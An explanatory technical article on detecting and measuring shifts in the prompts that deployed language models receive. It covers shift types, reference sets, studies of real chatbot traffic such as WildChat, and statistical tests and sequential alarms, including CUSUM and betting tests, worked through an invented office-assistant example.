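# Detecting and explaining shifts in the inputs that deployed language models receive

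## What an input shift is and what live traffic is compared with

An input shift is a difference between the distribution of prompts that a model receives now and the distribution in a chosen reference set. Engineers use the term drift for a shift that builds up over time. A prompt is the text a person sends to the model, including any attached documents. Before release, developers train and test the model on text they have assembled themselves. After release, the prompts come from whoever uses the product, and their mix changes as new customers arrive and people find new uses for it.

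Every method of detecting a shift starts from two samples. The reference set contains the prompts an operator uses as the standard, such as a test set or an earlier week of traffic. The current window is a recent sample of live prompts. A drift detector computes a number from the two samples and raises an alarm when the number passes a threshold. Its false alarm rate is how often it raises an alarm when nothing has changed.

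### Kinds of shift

Let x be a prompt and y its correct answer, or a label such as "harmful" or "harmless". P is the probability distribution the reference set is drawn from, and Q is the one the current window is drawn from.

An *input shift* means only that Q(x) ≠ P(x). A tax office's chatbot receives far more questions about filing deadlines in January than in June. This is an input shift whether or not the deadlines have changed.

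*Covariate shift* is an input shift in which the right answer to any given prompt stays the same, so that Q(x, y) = Q(x)P(y | x). For example, if an airline opens its chatbot to customers in Brazil, a third of the prompts might now arrive in Portuguese, but the right answer to a question about the baggage allowance is still the same.

In *label shift*, the mix of labels changes but the prompts that go with each label look the same as before: Q(x, y) = Q(y)P(x | y). *Detecting and Correcting for Label Shift with Black Box Predictors* (Lipton, Wang and Smola, 2018) uses medical diagnosis as its main example, because diseases cause symptoms and an epidemic brings more patients with the same symptoms. For a chatbot, the label can be the user's purpose. Suppose thieves discover a bank's chatbot, and dishonest prompts become ten times as common relative to honest ones, while both groups word their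 requests as before. If 1 in 100 people asking how to change the phone number on an account was a thief before, the odds rise from 1:99 to 10:99, so about 9 in 100 are thieves now.

*Concept drift* is a change in which answer is right for a given input: Q(y | x) ≠ P(y | x). For example, if a shop cuts its return period from 30 days to 14, "How long do I have to send these shoes back?" has a new correct answer, though the prompts may not change at all. The chapter *Environment and Distribution Shift* in the textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* gives the extreme case, in which every label flips while the distribution of inputs stays the same. Someone who sees only the inputs cannot detect this change.

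The categories overlap. The bank's trouble would also count as concept drift by the formula alone, since the probability that a given prompt is dishonest has risen. But that probability rose because the mix of people sending the prompts changed, whereas the shop changed the answer itself. Authors also use the terms differently. *Learning from Data Streams* (2022) applies "concept drift" to any change in the joint distribution of inputs and labels, and "virtual drift" to a change in the inputs alone. It excludes predictable changes, such as hotter weather every summer, so the tax office's January rush would not count as drift. *A Practical Guide to Streaming Continual Learning* (2026) divides virtual drift into "zoom-in" drift, where the inputs concentrate on a familiar region, and "expansionary" drift, where they spread into a region absent from the earlier data.

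### Changes in the model itself

The model can also change while the prompts and the right answers stay fixed. Lipton and colleagues imagine training a program in August to read chest X-rays. For months it marks about 0.1% of patients as having pneumonia, and in January it marks 5%. They reason that since the program is the same, the X-rays must have changed.

A company that rents a language model over the internet cannot reason this way, since the provider may replace the model without changing its name. *Evaluation Blindness* (2026) describes a case from March 2023, when developers using OpenAI's GPT-4 found that it followed instructions differently and wrote code in another style, though OpenAI had announced no update. Developers' forum posts revealed the change after about 168 hours, and no monitoring alert fired. *Evaluation Blindness* groups silent updates and input drift under "model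 drift", even though they call for different remedies. An operator can respond to an input shift with new test cases or training examples, whereas the first step after a silent update is to ask the provider for the earlier version.

To tell the two apart, an operator can send the same list of prompts every week. *A Distributional Framework for Behavioral Characterization and Risk Management* (2026) proposes a similar method, which records the distribution of a model's responses under set conditions and measures how far later responses depart from it. The comparison has to be between distributions because most models answer the same prompt somewhat differently each time. If the answers to the same prompts are clearly different, the users are not the cause. *Machine Psychometrics* (2026) lists changes that such a check might reveal, including fewer invented facts but more refusals.

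### Five possible reference sets

With an older kind of model, such as one that predicts loan defaults from a table, an operator can compare new applicants with the single table the model was trained on, but a language model has several possible reference sets. Developers first train it on a large body of text, mostly web pages, books and code (pretraining), and then on a much smaller set of example prompts with good answers (fine-tuning). They test it on another set. Often they also place a safety classifier in front of it, a model that marks prompts or answers as safe or unsafe, and use a sample of traffic to choose the score above which the classifier blocks (calibration). The operator can compare live traffic with any of these collections or with last month's traffic.

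| Reference set | Question the comparison answers | Can a company that rents the model see it? |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining text | Has the model met this subject or language before? | No, for most commercial models |
| Fine-tuning prompts | Do users ask for the tasks that developers taught the model? | Only if the company did its own fine-tuning |
| Test set | Do the test scores still describe the work that users bring? | Its own test set, yes; the provider's, at most in part |
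| Traffic used to calibrate a safety classifier | Do the classifier's error rates still hold? | Only if the company calibrated the classifier |
| Last month's traffic | What has changed lately? | Yes, if it keeps logs and may read them |

Pretraining text is the least useful of the five. Web pages do not look like requests, so a comparison with live prompts would find a large difference from the first day on. Fine-tuning prompts are much more like live prompts. In *Measuring Distribution Shift in User Prompts and Its Effects on LLM Performance*, Seegmiller and Preum (2026) define shift relative to fine-tuning prompts and compare 1,000 of them with 1,000 later prompts. They could do this because they fine-tuned the models themselves. Outsiders seldom can, because fine-tuning sets are often proprietary, as Zhao, Ren and colleagues (2024) note in *WildChat*, a paper that introduced a public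 collection of chatbot conversations.

The test set is the most important comparison for anyone who relies on test scores. Levit, Ledgard and colleagues (2026), in *Privacy-Preserving Data Drift Detection and Recovery for Large-Scale LLM Applications*, describe a Microsoft system that compares test sets with live traffic in an office suite serving hundreds of millions of people. They point out that if a test set contains too little of some task, the overall score is wrong and developers tune the product for the wrong mix of tasks. Their case also qualifies the last row of the table, because a company that owns the logs may still be unable to read them. Privacy rules forbid Microsoft's engineers to read the prompts.

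The large cloud companies give advice on choosing a baseline, though they wrote it for models that take tabular data. Google Cloud's *Introduction to Model Monitoring* distinguishes "skew", a departure from the training data, from "drift", a departure from past traffic. It recommends drift detection to customers who do not have the training data, which includes nearly every company that rents a language model. Microsoft's *Azure Machine Learning model monitoring* recommends training data as the baseline for inputs but allows recent traffic, and warns that the reference and current periods should not overlap. Comparison with past traffic can miss gradual change if the reference set moves forward each month. A topic whose share of traffic grows by one percentage point a month never differs much from the month before, even though it grows by twelve points in a year.

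A company with no traffic yet can put together its own reference set. The monitoring vendor DataRobot asks customers for at least 20 rows of prompts and responses, which they may take from documentation, write by hand or generate. A random sample of only 20 rows has about a 36% chance (0.95²⁰ ≈ 0.36) of missing a kind of request that makes up 5% of real traffic. Those requests would then look new when they first appeared in live traffic.

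### Why operators watch the inputs

Few live answers come labelled as right or wrong, so it is hard to learn whether a model still works by checking its answers. In *Measuring Distributional Shifts in Text*, Gupta, Rastegarpanah and colleagues (2023) give this as the reason for monitoring inputs. They argue that a shift in the data can be an early sign of worse performance where quick feedback or human judgement is not feasible.

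Thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons do little to fill the gap because few users click them. Nam, Salawa and Chandra (2025), in *Reading Between the Lines*, examined nine weeks of logs from 372 developers who used a coding assistant inside Google. The developers rated about 200 of some 36,000 turns, or 0.6%, and those ratings touched 2% of conversations. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) also cautions that users of Anthropic's Claude who rate answers are self-selected and that their conversations may differ from ordinary traffic. Among those who rated an answer in October 2024, 75.7% gave a thumbs-up. In one set of rated document requests from the Microsoft system, 70.5% of ratings were positive. By contrast, when Nam and colleagues had a language model score the mood of the developers' follow-up messages, it scored about 7% of turns as negative and 1% as positive.

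Many users give no sign when an answer fails them. In *Invisible Failures in Human-AI Interactions*, Potts and Sudhof (2026) had Claude Opus 4.6 assess 100,000 conversations from 2023 and 2024, and it found some failure in 62,557 of them. In 79% of those, the user gave no overt indication of a problem. The failure was visible in 12%, and the rest were mixed. Potts and Sudhof then had four newer models answer 2,000 of the opening prompts from these conversations. Failures became much rarer, but most were still invisible. A monitor that relies on user complaints would therefore miss most failures.

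Inputs are available immediately for every conversation, but they are only a proxy, and there is little evidence that such proxies work in practice. *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems in Production* (Naveed, Pasquini and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 78 sources that present a monitoring approach or tool, and only nine of them evaluated it in live production.

### Embeddings, LLM judges and safety classifiers

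Most methods for comparing prompts use at least one of three tools. The first is an embedding, a list of numbers that represents a text. A neural network computes embeddings so that texts with similar meanings lie close together. "Add up column B" and "What is the total of the second column?" share almost no words, but a good embedding model places them near each other. A program can then compare two prompts by calculating the distance between their embeddings.

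An LLM judge is a language model that decides whether a description fits a text, or which of two answers is better. Potts and Sudhof used one to find failures, and Seegmiller and Preum used GPT-4o to choose between the answers of two models. Judges are cheap enough to run on many conversations, but their reliability depends on the question. Hicke and Tomlinson (2026), in *Adopt ≠ Adapt*, asked GPT-4o-mini whether users had completed their task, and compared its verdicts with those of two people. They measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. The model scored 0.29 with one person and 0.12 with the other. The two people scored only 0.25 with each other, so the low agreement was partly due to the question.

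Safety classifiers score each prompt or answer for harm, and the operator blocks whatever scores above a threshold. Two classifiers can disagree widely on the same text, so the measured share of harmful prompts depends heavily on which one is used. Zhao and colleagues ran two toxicity classifiers, Detoxify and OpenAI's Moderation tool, on the user turns in their collection. Detoxify flagged 8.12% of turns and Moderation flagged 6.05%, but both flagged only 3.73%. When the researchers manually checked turns that only one tool had flagged, most were toxic.

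### WildChat

Companies rarely publish what their customers type, so much of the research on input shift relies on WildChat, a collection of chatbot conversations built by Zhao and colleagues. They put two free chatbots, one using GPT-3.5-Turbo and the other GPT-4, on Hugging Face, a website where programmers share models. Visitors needed no account but had to agree to the publication of their conversations. Between 9 April 2023 and 1 May 2024, the chatbots collected 1,039,785 conversations from 204,736 IP addresses. About 53% of the turns are in English. Each conversation is recorded with a time, a country and state, and a scrambled form of the IP address, so researchers can split the prompts by month, place or approximate user. Seegmiller and Preum chose WildChat for that reason, and found that its prompts shift measurably over the months.

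WildChat's visitors were not typical. Zhao and colleagues expect that most of them worked in or around information technology, that links on Reddit brought in particular communities, and that anonymity attracted people with toxic requests. Hicke and Tomlinson compared a later, larger release of WildChat, using data from before September 2024, with conversations from April to September 2024 on Microsoft's consumer chatbot, Bing Copilot. Among occasional users, programming made up 14.5% of WildChat conversations and 5.1% of Copilot's, creative writing 21.6% and 3.5%, and travel 0.6% and 3.2%. Overall, WildChat's mix of topics was closer to that of Copilot's heaviest users than to that of its occasional users. Customers of a bank or an airline would presumably differ even more from WildChat's visitors.

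Some changes in the record also come from the service. The GPT-4 chatbot received no traffic from July to October 2023 because the researchers had suspended it for lack of money. Zhao and colleagues attribute a sharp fall in the share of toxic answers after June 2023 mainly to an OpenAI model update on 27 June. Real changes in the prompts can also occur without individual users changing their habits. In the Copilot data, Hicke and Tomlinson found that individuals changed little over six months and that newcomers with different habits drove the overall trends.

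### An office assistant

An invented example, small enough to check by hand, can show how detection methods compare on the same data. A company gives its staff an office assistant that runs on a rented model. The reference set is 1,000 prompts from March, which the company has graded and also uses as its test set. The current window is 1,000 prompts from October. Five of the October prompts are harmful. They ask for an email in the finance director's name that tells a colleague to pay a fake invoice, and none of the March prompts make a similar request.

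| Kind of prompt | Reference set | Current window | Q(x) / P(x) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spreadsheet formula | 50 | 120 | 2.4 |
| Other familiar kinds | 950 | 875 | 0.92 |
| Harmful, never seen before | 0 | 5 | undefined |

The growth in formula requests is zoom-in drift, and the fake-invoice prompts are expansionary drift. If the spreadsheet program also replaced an old function with a new one in the summer, the correct answer to some formula requests would change. That would be concept drift, and it would not affect any of the counts in the table.

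The last column shows why the new harmful prompts pose a different kind of problem from the formulas. Dive into Deep Learning explains that, under covariate shift, one can correct for a changed mix by weighting each old example by Q(x)/P(x). Suppose the assistant answered 60% of formula prompts and 90% of the others correctly in March, for a score of 88.5%. Counting each formula prompt 2.4 times and each of the others 0.92 times gives an estimate of about 86% for October, however the assistant handles the five harmful prompts. The method can't estimate accuracy on those five because the reference set contains no example to weight.

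## Statistical tests on simple features of prompts

The simplest drift detectors reduce each prompt to one number, such as its length or a safety classifier's score, or to one category, such as its language or topic. Operators can store these features without storing the text, which helps when privacy rules bar engineers from reading prompts. Language models often assign the topic labels, and a later section covers how reliable those labels are.

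Length is the easiest feature of a prompt to record, and it does drift. In *A Year in LLM Serving*, Nixon, Durbin and colleagues (2026) analysed 6.12 billion requests that a commercial platform served between April 2025 and April 2026. They used counts of tokens, the words and pieces of words that a model processes, and did not need the text itself. Inputs grew longer over the year and outputs grew shorter. Across the whole period, requests averaged about 5,800 input tokens and 410 output tokens. Nixon and colleagues associate long inputs and short outputs with coding tools and agents. Growth in such uses could explain the trend, but lengths alone are not enough to confirm it.

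Lengths also vary over the day. *ServeGen* (2025), another study of production traffic, describes a model whose inputs were 13% longer in the afternoon than at midnight, while its outputs were 18% shorter. An operator who compares nighttime prompts with afternoon ones will detect a shift that happens every day, so both sets should cover the same hours and weekdays.

### Tests for numbers

The usual test for a number is the Kolmogorov-Smirnov (KS) test. Let F_P(x) be the share of reference prompts with length x or less, and F_Q(x) the same share in the current window. The KS statistic is the largest gap between the two:

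D = max over x of |F_P(x) − F_Q(x)|

If 40% of March prompts and 30% of October prompts have at most 50 words, the gap at that length is 0.10. D is the largest such gap at any length. With 1,000 prompts in each set, a test with a 5% false alarm rate raises an alarm when D exceeds about 0.061.

In the office example, formula requests grew from 5% to 12% of prompts. If every formula request is shorter than every other prompt, D is 0.07, and the p-value (the probability of a gap at least that large if nothing had changed) is about 0.015. But if formula requests have the same distribution of lengths as the other prompts, D stays near zero however common they become. The five harmful prompts can move D by at most 0.005, even if a safety classifier gives them the five highest scores.

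Tests differ in which changes they detect best. DataEval's *Distribution Shift*, a guide to a software library for checking machine-learning data, describes KS as most sensitive to shifts in the centre of the distribution. The Anderson-Darling test gives more weight to the tails, so it suits detecting changes in rare, extreme scores, though it may also react to noise that doesn't affect the model. The Mann-Whitney test reacts to a change in the median, so it would miss a month in which very short and very long prompts both became more common.

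KS also does not measure how far the values moved. If the longest tenth of prompts became ten times longer, D would still be at most 0.1. The Wasserstein distance does measure this. For prompt length, it is the average number of words by which lengths must change to turn one distribution into the other. *FineServe* (Zhang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) applied both measures to the number of requests per second in consecutive five-minute windows of live language-model traffic. Traffic to small models shifted most, and traffic to the largest models stayed fairly stable. The study did not examine what the prompts contained.

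### Tests for categories

Languages and topics have no natural order. du Pisanie, Budde and colleagues (2023), in *A critical review of existing and new population stability testing procedures*, point out that this makes the KS test hard to use, since D depends on the order in which someone lists the categories. The chi-square test needs no order. It compares the observed count O in each category and each set with the count E that one would expect if both sets had the same mix:

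X² = Σ (O − E)² / E

The office received 170 formula requests among 2,000 prompts, so we would expect 85 in each month if the rate had not changed. It received 50 in the first month and 120 in the second. Treating all other prompts as a second category gives X² = 31.5, against an alarm threshold of 3.84 for two categories and a 5% false alarm rate. The square root of X² is the z-score, so the rise is 5.6 times its standard error. Chance alone would produce a difference this large about twice in 100 million comparisons.

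The G-test uses the same counts in a different formula:

G = 2 Σ O ln(O / E)

Here G is 32.4, and the threshold is the same. Ba (2026), in *Asymptotic Divergence-Based Monitoring for Data Drift in Production AI Systems*, recommends the G-test as the basic alarm and then splits G into a contribution from each category. With all three rows of the office table, formula requests contribute 75% of G, harmful prompts 17% and everything else 8%. Ba's default rule shortlists any category that contributes more than 2/r of the total, where r is the number of categories. The cutoff here is two thirds, so only formula requests qualify. Ba also reads the sign of a contribution as the direction of change, but contributions are never negative when both sets are samples, so the operator has to check the counts to see whether a category grew or shrank.

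Both tests assume that each prompt is an independent draw, which is doubtful for real traffic. Nixon and colleagues found that most models on the platform, including many heavily used ones, received the majority of their requests from relatively few users. If a single accountant sent all 70 extra formula requests in October, the p-value would greatly overstate the evidence that the staff's habits had changed.

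### Measuring the size of a shift

Banks have long monitored loan applicants with the population stability index (PSI). Let p_j be the share of category j in the reference set and q_j its share in the current window. Then

PSI = Σ (q_j − p_j) ln(q_j / p_j)

Potgieter, Van Zyl and colleagues (2023) trace the population stability index and its customary thresholds to Lewis (1994) in *The Population Resemblance Statistic*. Under these thresholds, a value below 0.10 requires no action, a value from 0.10 to 0.25 calls for investigation, and a higher value may mean the model has to be rebuilt. To apply the index to a numeric feature such as prompt length, the operator must first divide its range into bins, and the choice of bins affects the result.

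The Jensen-Shannon distance compares each set with the average of the two, a_j = (p_j + q_j) / 2:

JS distance = √[ ½ Σ p_j log₂(p_j / a_j) + ½ Σ q_j log₂(q_j / a_j) ]

With logarithms to base 2, it runs from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for distributions with no category in common.

For the rise in formula requests from 5% to 12%, PSI is 0.07 × ln(0.12/0.05) + (−0.07) × ln(0.88/0.95), or about 0.067. The customary rule treats a value this small as no change, although the chi-square test indicates that chance alone would produce such a difference less than once in ten million samples. The Jensen-Shannon distance is about 0.11. The measures lead to different conclusions about whether the shift is large. Du Pisanie and colleagues propose an effect size that divides the change in each share by √(p_j(1 − p_j)) and averages the results, weighted by p_j. They recommend treating values above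 0.1 as practically significant.

| Measure | Value for the rise from 5% to 12% | Threshold | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| z-score | 5.6 | 1.96 | Alarm |
| Chi-square | 31.5 | 3.84 | Alarm |
| G | 32.4 | 3.84 | Alarm |
| PSI | 0.067 | 0.10 (customary) | No action |
| Jensen-Shannon distance | 0.11 | None in general use | A small value on a scale from 0 to 1 |
| Effect size of du Pisanie and colleagues | 0.32 | 0.10 (recommended) | Practically significant |

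The first three rows test whether the mix of prompts changed at all, and the last three measure how much it changed. The test results depend heavily on sample size. If the office had collected only 100 prompts a month with the same shares, PSI would still be 0.067, but z would be 1.8 and none of the three tests would raise an alarm. Conversely, du Pisanie and colleagues imagine a bank whose share of male customers moves from 50% to 50.5% in a sample of 100,000. Treating the earlier share as exact, they get a p-value of 0.15%, though they expect most practitioners to consider the change trivial.

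In *Statistical properties of the population stability index*, Yurdakul and Naranjo object that people use the PSI cutoffs of 0.10 and 0.25 without reference to error rates, and they derive thresholds that depend on the sample size. Ba reproduces these thresholds. For ten categories and a 5% false alarm rate, the threshold is 0.338 with 100 observations in each set and 0.034 with 1,000. In Ba's example, a banking chatbot receives 5,000 prompts in each of two weeks, and the share of questions about account balances rises from 25% to 33%. The G statistic is 90.4, far above its threshold of 9.49, but PSI is only 0.036, below the 0.10 cutoff.

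Small samples make fixed PSI thresholds unreliable. Potgieter and colleagues simulated samples of 50 from an unchanged population with ten categories, and PSI reached 0.25 in 24% of them. They also criticise PSI because it almost never reached 0.25 in samples of 500 from a population whose true PSI was 0.1. This criticism is weaker, because an operator who wants alerts only for shifts above 0.25 would want that result. A PSI threshold adjusted for sample size works almost like the G-test, so it no longer helps to judge whether a shift is large enough to matter.

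As a better solution, Potgieter and colleagues propose choosing a tolerable change in advance and testing whether the actual change exceeds it. In the office, the 95% confidence interval for the rise in formula requests runs from 4.6 to 9.4 percentage points. The share has almost certainly risen, but an operator who tolerates a rise of five points cannot be sure that the actual rise exceeds that. The March test scores can help set the tolerance. The assistant scored 30 points lower on formula requests than on other prompts, so each additional percentage point of formula requests lowers the expected score by 0.3 points. If the company can accept a three-point fall in the expected score, it can tolerate a rise of ten percentage points in the share of formula requests.

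### Vanished and new kinds of prompt

PSI is the sum of two Kullback-Leibler divergences, one in each direction:

D(P‖Q) = Σ p_j ln(p_j / q_j) and D(Q‖P) = Σ q_j ln(q_j / p_j)

D(P‖Q) weights each category by its share in the reference set, so it is most sensitive to kinds of prompt that have disappeared. D(Q‖P) weights by current shares and is most sensitive to new kinds. If a category falls from 5% of prompts to 0.1%, D(P‖Q) is about 0.15 and D(Q‖P) only about 0.05. If it rises from 0.1% to 5%, the two values are swapped. Ba recommends D(Q‖P) as the default, because operators mainly want to know whether users have moved away from what the model was trained on.

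The fake-invoice prompts are an extreme case because their share in March was zero. Their term in D(P‖Q) is therefore zero, and the total is an unremarkable 0.034. In D(Q‖P) their term requires a division by zero, which makes both that divergence and PSI infinite. The operator could replace the zero with a small number, but the result would then depend on the number chosen. PSI for the three rows is 0.078 with 0.0005 and 0.110, which is above the usual threshold, with one in a million. Merging the harmful prompts with another category avoids the division by zero, but the operator can then no longer see them separately.

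Ba recommends the Jensen-Shannon divergence when some categories are small, because it stays finite when a category is missing from either set. But the divergence is not very sensitive to rare new prompts. Adding the harmful prompts as a third category only raises the distance in the office example from 0.108 to 0.120.

### Sample sizes for rare prompts

If harmful prompts were equally common in March and October, each of the five would be equally likely to fall in either month. The chance that all five fall in the same month is 2 × (½)⁵, or about 0.06, so the jump from zero to five is not quite significant at the usual 5% level. A sixth harmful prompt in October would lower the probability to 0.03. Approximate tests put the p-value for the five prompts below 5%, at 0.025 by chi-square and 0.008 by G. Ba notes that these approximations require expected counts of at least five, and the expected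 count here is 2.5 in each month. Operators should use an exact calculation for rare prompts.

Finding no harmful prompts in the March sample is also weak evidence, because with a sample of 1,000, that result is compatible with a true rate of up to 0.3% at 95% confidence.

If harmful prompts make up 0.5% of traffic, a random sample of n prompts contains none of them with probability 0.995ⁿ. For a 95% chance of including at least one, n must be about 600. If the rate is one in 10,000, n must be about 30,000. To reach the 5% level in a statistical test, the office would need six harmful prompts in its October sample and none in a reference set of the same size. For a 95% chance of collecting those six, it would need about 2,100 prompts from October.

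An operator can sometimes spot a problem without a statistical alarm. For example, a single request for a fake invoice proves that somebody has attempted fraud, if anyone recognises it. DataEval's guide distinguishes drift detection, which examines a whole batch, from out-of-distribution detection, which scores each item. It warns that a batch can pass a drift check while containing a few serious anomalies.

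### What "Failing Loudly" found

*Failing Loudly* (Rabanser, Günnemann and Lipton, 2018) is an influential comparison of shift detectors. It used two sets of images, handwritten digits from MNIST and small photographs from CIFAR-10. The researchers altered the test images in known ways, for example by adding noise, rotating them or removing many images of one class. They tried several ways of condensing each image into a few numbers, and several tests on those numbers. Each detector received between 10 and 10,000 test images and used a 5% significance level.

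The best detector overall ran a separate KS test on the probability that an ordinary image classifier gave to each class. Averaged over all the simulated shifts, it detected 47% of them with 100 images, 70% with 1,000 and 79% with 10,000. The shift closest to a change in the mix of prompts was the removal of images from one class, which it detected only 7% of the time with 100 images and 40% with 1,000. Rabanser and colleagues were surprised that testing each number separately worked about as well as testing all the numbers jointly.

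They also found an unintended shift between MNIST's original training and test sets. The split was supposedly random, but the sixes in the training set lean slightly further to the right. The p-value was 2.7 × 10⁻¹⁰, but their check for harmful shifts classed the difference as harmless.

Rabanser and colleagues tested whether two distributions were exactly equal, and they left text and continuous streams of data to future work. Later methods often ignore differences too small to matter, as Potgieter and colleagues do with their tolerance. DataEval calculates one of its tests as if batches of more than 75 items had only 75, so a large batch does not raise an alarm when the average changes by less than about 0.2 standard deviations. Gupta and colleagues, among others, have since used embeddings to extend drift detection to text. Classifier outputs worked well for detecting shifts in images,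 which suggests testing the scores that an existing safety classifier gives to prompts, though the evidence from images may not carry over.

### Testing many features at once

An operator who monitors 20 independent features, each at a 5% false alarm rate, has a 64% chance (1 − 0.95²⁰) of at least one false alarm when nothing has changed. Testing a single feature every week also makes a false alarm more likely over time, which the next section covers.

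Rabanser and colleagues used the Bonferroni correction, which divides the permitted false alarm rate by the number of features. With 20 features and a permitted rate of 5%, a feature raises an alarm only if its p-value is below 0.0025. This keeps the chance of any false alarm at or below 5%, even if the features depend on one another, as word and token counts do. The p-value for the rise in formula requests would still be far below 0.0025, but October would have to contain ten harmful prompts instead of six to raise an alarm.

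The Benjamini-Hochberg procedure is less strict than the Bonferroni correction. It sorts the p-values of K features from smallest to largest, finds the last one that is no larger than its rank times 0.05/K, and flags the feature with that p-value and all those before it. If the tests are independent, this limits the expected proportion of false alarms among the flagged features to 5%. Ba recommends the procedure and gives an example in which it flags six of 50 groups of prompts. Bonferroni would flag five, since five of the listed p-values are below its limit of 0.001, although Ba writes that it would flag only one.

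Neither correction helps when only the combination of features changes. Suppose that in March the English-speaking staff asked for formulas and the French-speaking staff for translations, and in October they swapped. The totals for each language and each task could stay the same, so tests on single features would detect nothing. An operator can add the combination of language and task as a new feature, but each added feature makes the correction stricter.

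When a test raises an alarm, the operator learns which feature changed. An alert that formula requests rose from 5% to 12% is clear and useful, but the office can receive it only if somebody has already created a category for formula requests. If the monitor recorded only length, language and a few broad topics, the fake-invoice prompts would probably appear as five more short English requests for help with an email.

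## Raising alarms on a continuous stream of prompts

The tests in the previous section compare two samples once. An operator watching live traffic would like to repeat the comparison every hour, and the false alarms then add up. A test with a 5% false alarm rate, run on 24 independent batches a day, raises 1.2 false alarms a day on average. The chance of at least one on a given day is 71% (1 − 0.95²⁴).

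The Bonferroni correction is a poor remedy here. To keep the chance of any false alarm in a year at 5%, each of the 8,760 hourly tests would need a significance level of about 0.0006%, and a test that strict misses all but large shifts. The correction is also stricter than necessary when windows overlap. If a monitor tests the latest 1,000 prompts after every new prompt, consecutive windows share 999 prompts and give nearly identical results.

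Continuous monitoring therefore needs different measures of quality. *Learning to Detect Shifts in Unstructured Data Streams via Monitoring-by-Betting* (Zhou, Ouyang and colleagues, 2026) uses two. The average run length is the average time until a false alarm if nothing changes, which is 20 hours for the hourly test above. The detection delay is the number of prompts that arrive between a change and the alarm. A higher alarm threshold makes false alarms less frequent but detection slower.

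### Thresholds from quiet traffic

An operator can choose a threshold by running the whole monitor on traffic that contains no shift. *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers* (Leong, 2026) does this for a monitor that applies the KS test to classifier scores in a sliding window. Leong ran the monitor on 50 streams of harmless prompts, recorded the highest KS statistic in each stream, and set the threshold at the 97th percentile of those 50 values. The simulated windows overlap just as the live ones do, so the threshold accounts for the overlap. But the threshold depends on the few highest of the 50 values, so one unusual stream can change it, and the resulting false alarm rate applies only to streams of the same length.

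Cobb, Van Looveren and Klaise (2021), in *Sequential Multivariate Change Detection with Calibrated and Memoryless False Detection Rates*, let the threshold vary over time instead. They use simulations to target a chosen average run length and keep the false alarm rate the same at every step. The alternative is a formula that guarantees a minimum run length, but *Towards Practicable Sequential Shift Detectors* (2023) warns that the true run length is then likely to be orders of magnitude longer. It concludes that such formulas cannot match a monitor to the number of false alarms a team is willing to handle. A team that would accept one false alarm a month might get one in ten years, and would wait longer than necessary for real alarms.

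The office could simulate quiet traffic from its March prompts. If it draws them at random, it breaks up conversations and mixes mornings with evenings, and the simulated streams will vary less than real ones. Replaying whole days keeps those patterns but leaves the office only 31 days to draw from.

### Cumulative-sum charts

A sliding window forgets old prompts, so a small but lasting shift may never make any single window look unusual. A cumulative-sum (CUSUM) chart, a method that Page introduced in 1954, adds up weak evidence over time. Xie (2026), in *Sequential Statistical Inference for Large Language Models*, argues for treating deployed language models as a problem of statistical process control, the field in which engineers use such charts to monitor production. The chart keeps a running total that never falls below zero:

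S_t = max(0, S_{t−1} + s_t)

Here s_t is the logarithm of the new prompt's probability after the suspected shift divided by its probability before the shift. If formula requests rise from 5% of prompts in March to 12% in October, each formula request adds ln(0.12/0.05) = 0.875 to the total, and every other prompt subtracts 0.077. At the March rate, 100 prompts lower the total by 2.9 on average, so it keeps returning to zero. At the October rate, 100 prompts raise it by 3.8 on average.

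With an alarm threshold of 9.21, the natural logarithm of 10,000, the average run length is at least 10,000 prompts if the prompts are independent. A sudden rise to 12% would trigger an alarm after about 240 prompts. At 1,000 prompts a month, the office would learn of the change in just over a week and would have at most one false alarm every ten months on average.

The drawback is that someone must choose the feature and the size of the shift beforehand. A chart for formula requests would count the fake-invoice prompts as "other" and subtract 0.077 for each.

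### Betting tests

A betting test turns evidence of a shift into the winnings of an imaginary gambler. The gambler starts with a wealth of 1 and, before each prompt arrives, bets that some feature T will exceed its reference mean μ. The size of the bet is λ. Wealth then changes by this factor:

W_t = W_{t−1} × (1 + λ(T_t − μ))

In the office example, let T be 1 for a formula request and 0 for any other prompt, so that μ is 0.05. With λ = 1.47, a formula request multiplies wealth by 2.4 and any other prompt multiplies it by 0.926. While formula requests stay at 5% of prompts, the expected factor is 0.05 × 2.4 + 0.95 × 0.926 = 1, so the gambler can't expect to gain. The logarithms of the two factors are the scores in the CUSUM chart.

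The test raises an alarm when wealth reaches 1/α, which is 20 for α = 5%. Ville's inequality guarantees that if nothing has changed, the probability of wealth ever reaching 1/α is at most α, however long the test runs and however often someone looks at it. *Nonparametric Two-Sample Testing by Betting* (2021) uses this result to build tests for a difference between two samples. It also notes that with the ideal bet, the logarithm of wealth grows after a shift at a rate equal to the divergence D(Q‖P). This rate is 0.038 per prompt for formula requests, so wealth would rise from 1 to 20 in about 80 prompts.

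The guarantee needs three assumptions:

- T stays within fixed bounds, and the bets are small enough that wealth cannot fall below zero.
- The gambler chooses λ before seeing the prompt.
- While nothing has changed, the expected value of T, given all earlier prompts, is exactly μ.

The last assumption is hard to meet, partly because the operator has only an estimate of μ. Leong simulated streams of 500 classifier scores with a permitted false alarm rate of 5%. The actual rate was at most 0.8% when μ was known, and between 1.0% and 4.5% when Leong estimated it from 500 scores. Both results are within the limit, but an error in μ can add more wealth over a longer stream. Zhou and colleagues prove that their version controls the average run length as the reference set grows without limit. In their experiments, 30 reference examples were enough.

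Prompts also depend on one another. An accountant who has just asked for a formula is likely to ask for another, so after one formula request the expected value of T is well above 0.05. Xie points out that users adapt to earlier answers and that tools create feedback loops, which makes independence hard to defend for deployed models. Leong suggests sampling prompts from separate sessions, but cautions that this may reduce the dependence without removing it.

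A long quiet period can also delay the alarm. If the gambler keeps λ at 1.47 through 1,000 prompts at the March rate, wealth typically shrinks to less than a trillionth of its starting value. If formula requests then rose to 12%, the alarm would take about 850 prompts instead of 80. Smaller bets during quiet periods reduce the loss. CUSUM avoids most of it by resetting wealth to 1 whenever it falls below 1. The Shiryaev-Roberts procedure starts a new gambler at every prompt and adds up their wealth. Neither procedure has the lifetime guarantee. An alarm at a wealth of c ensures only that the average run length is at least c, so the CUSUM chart above needed a threshold of 10,000 rather than 20.

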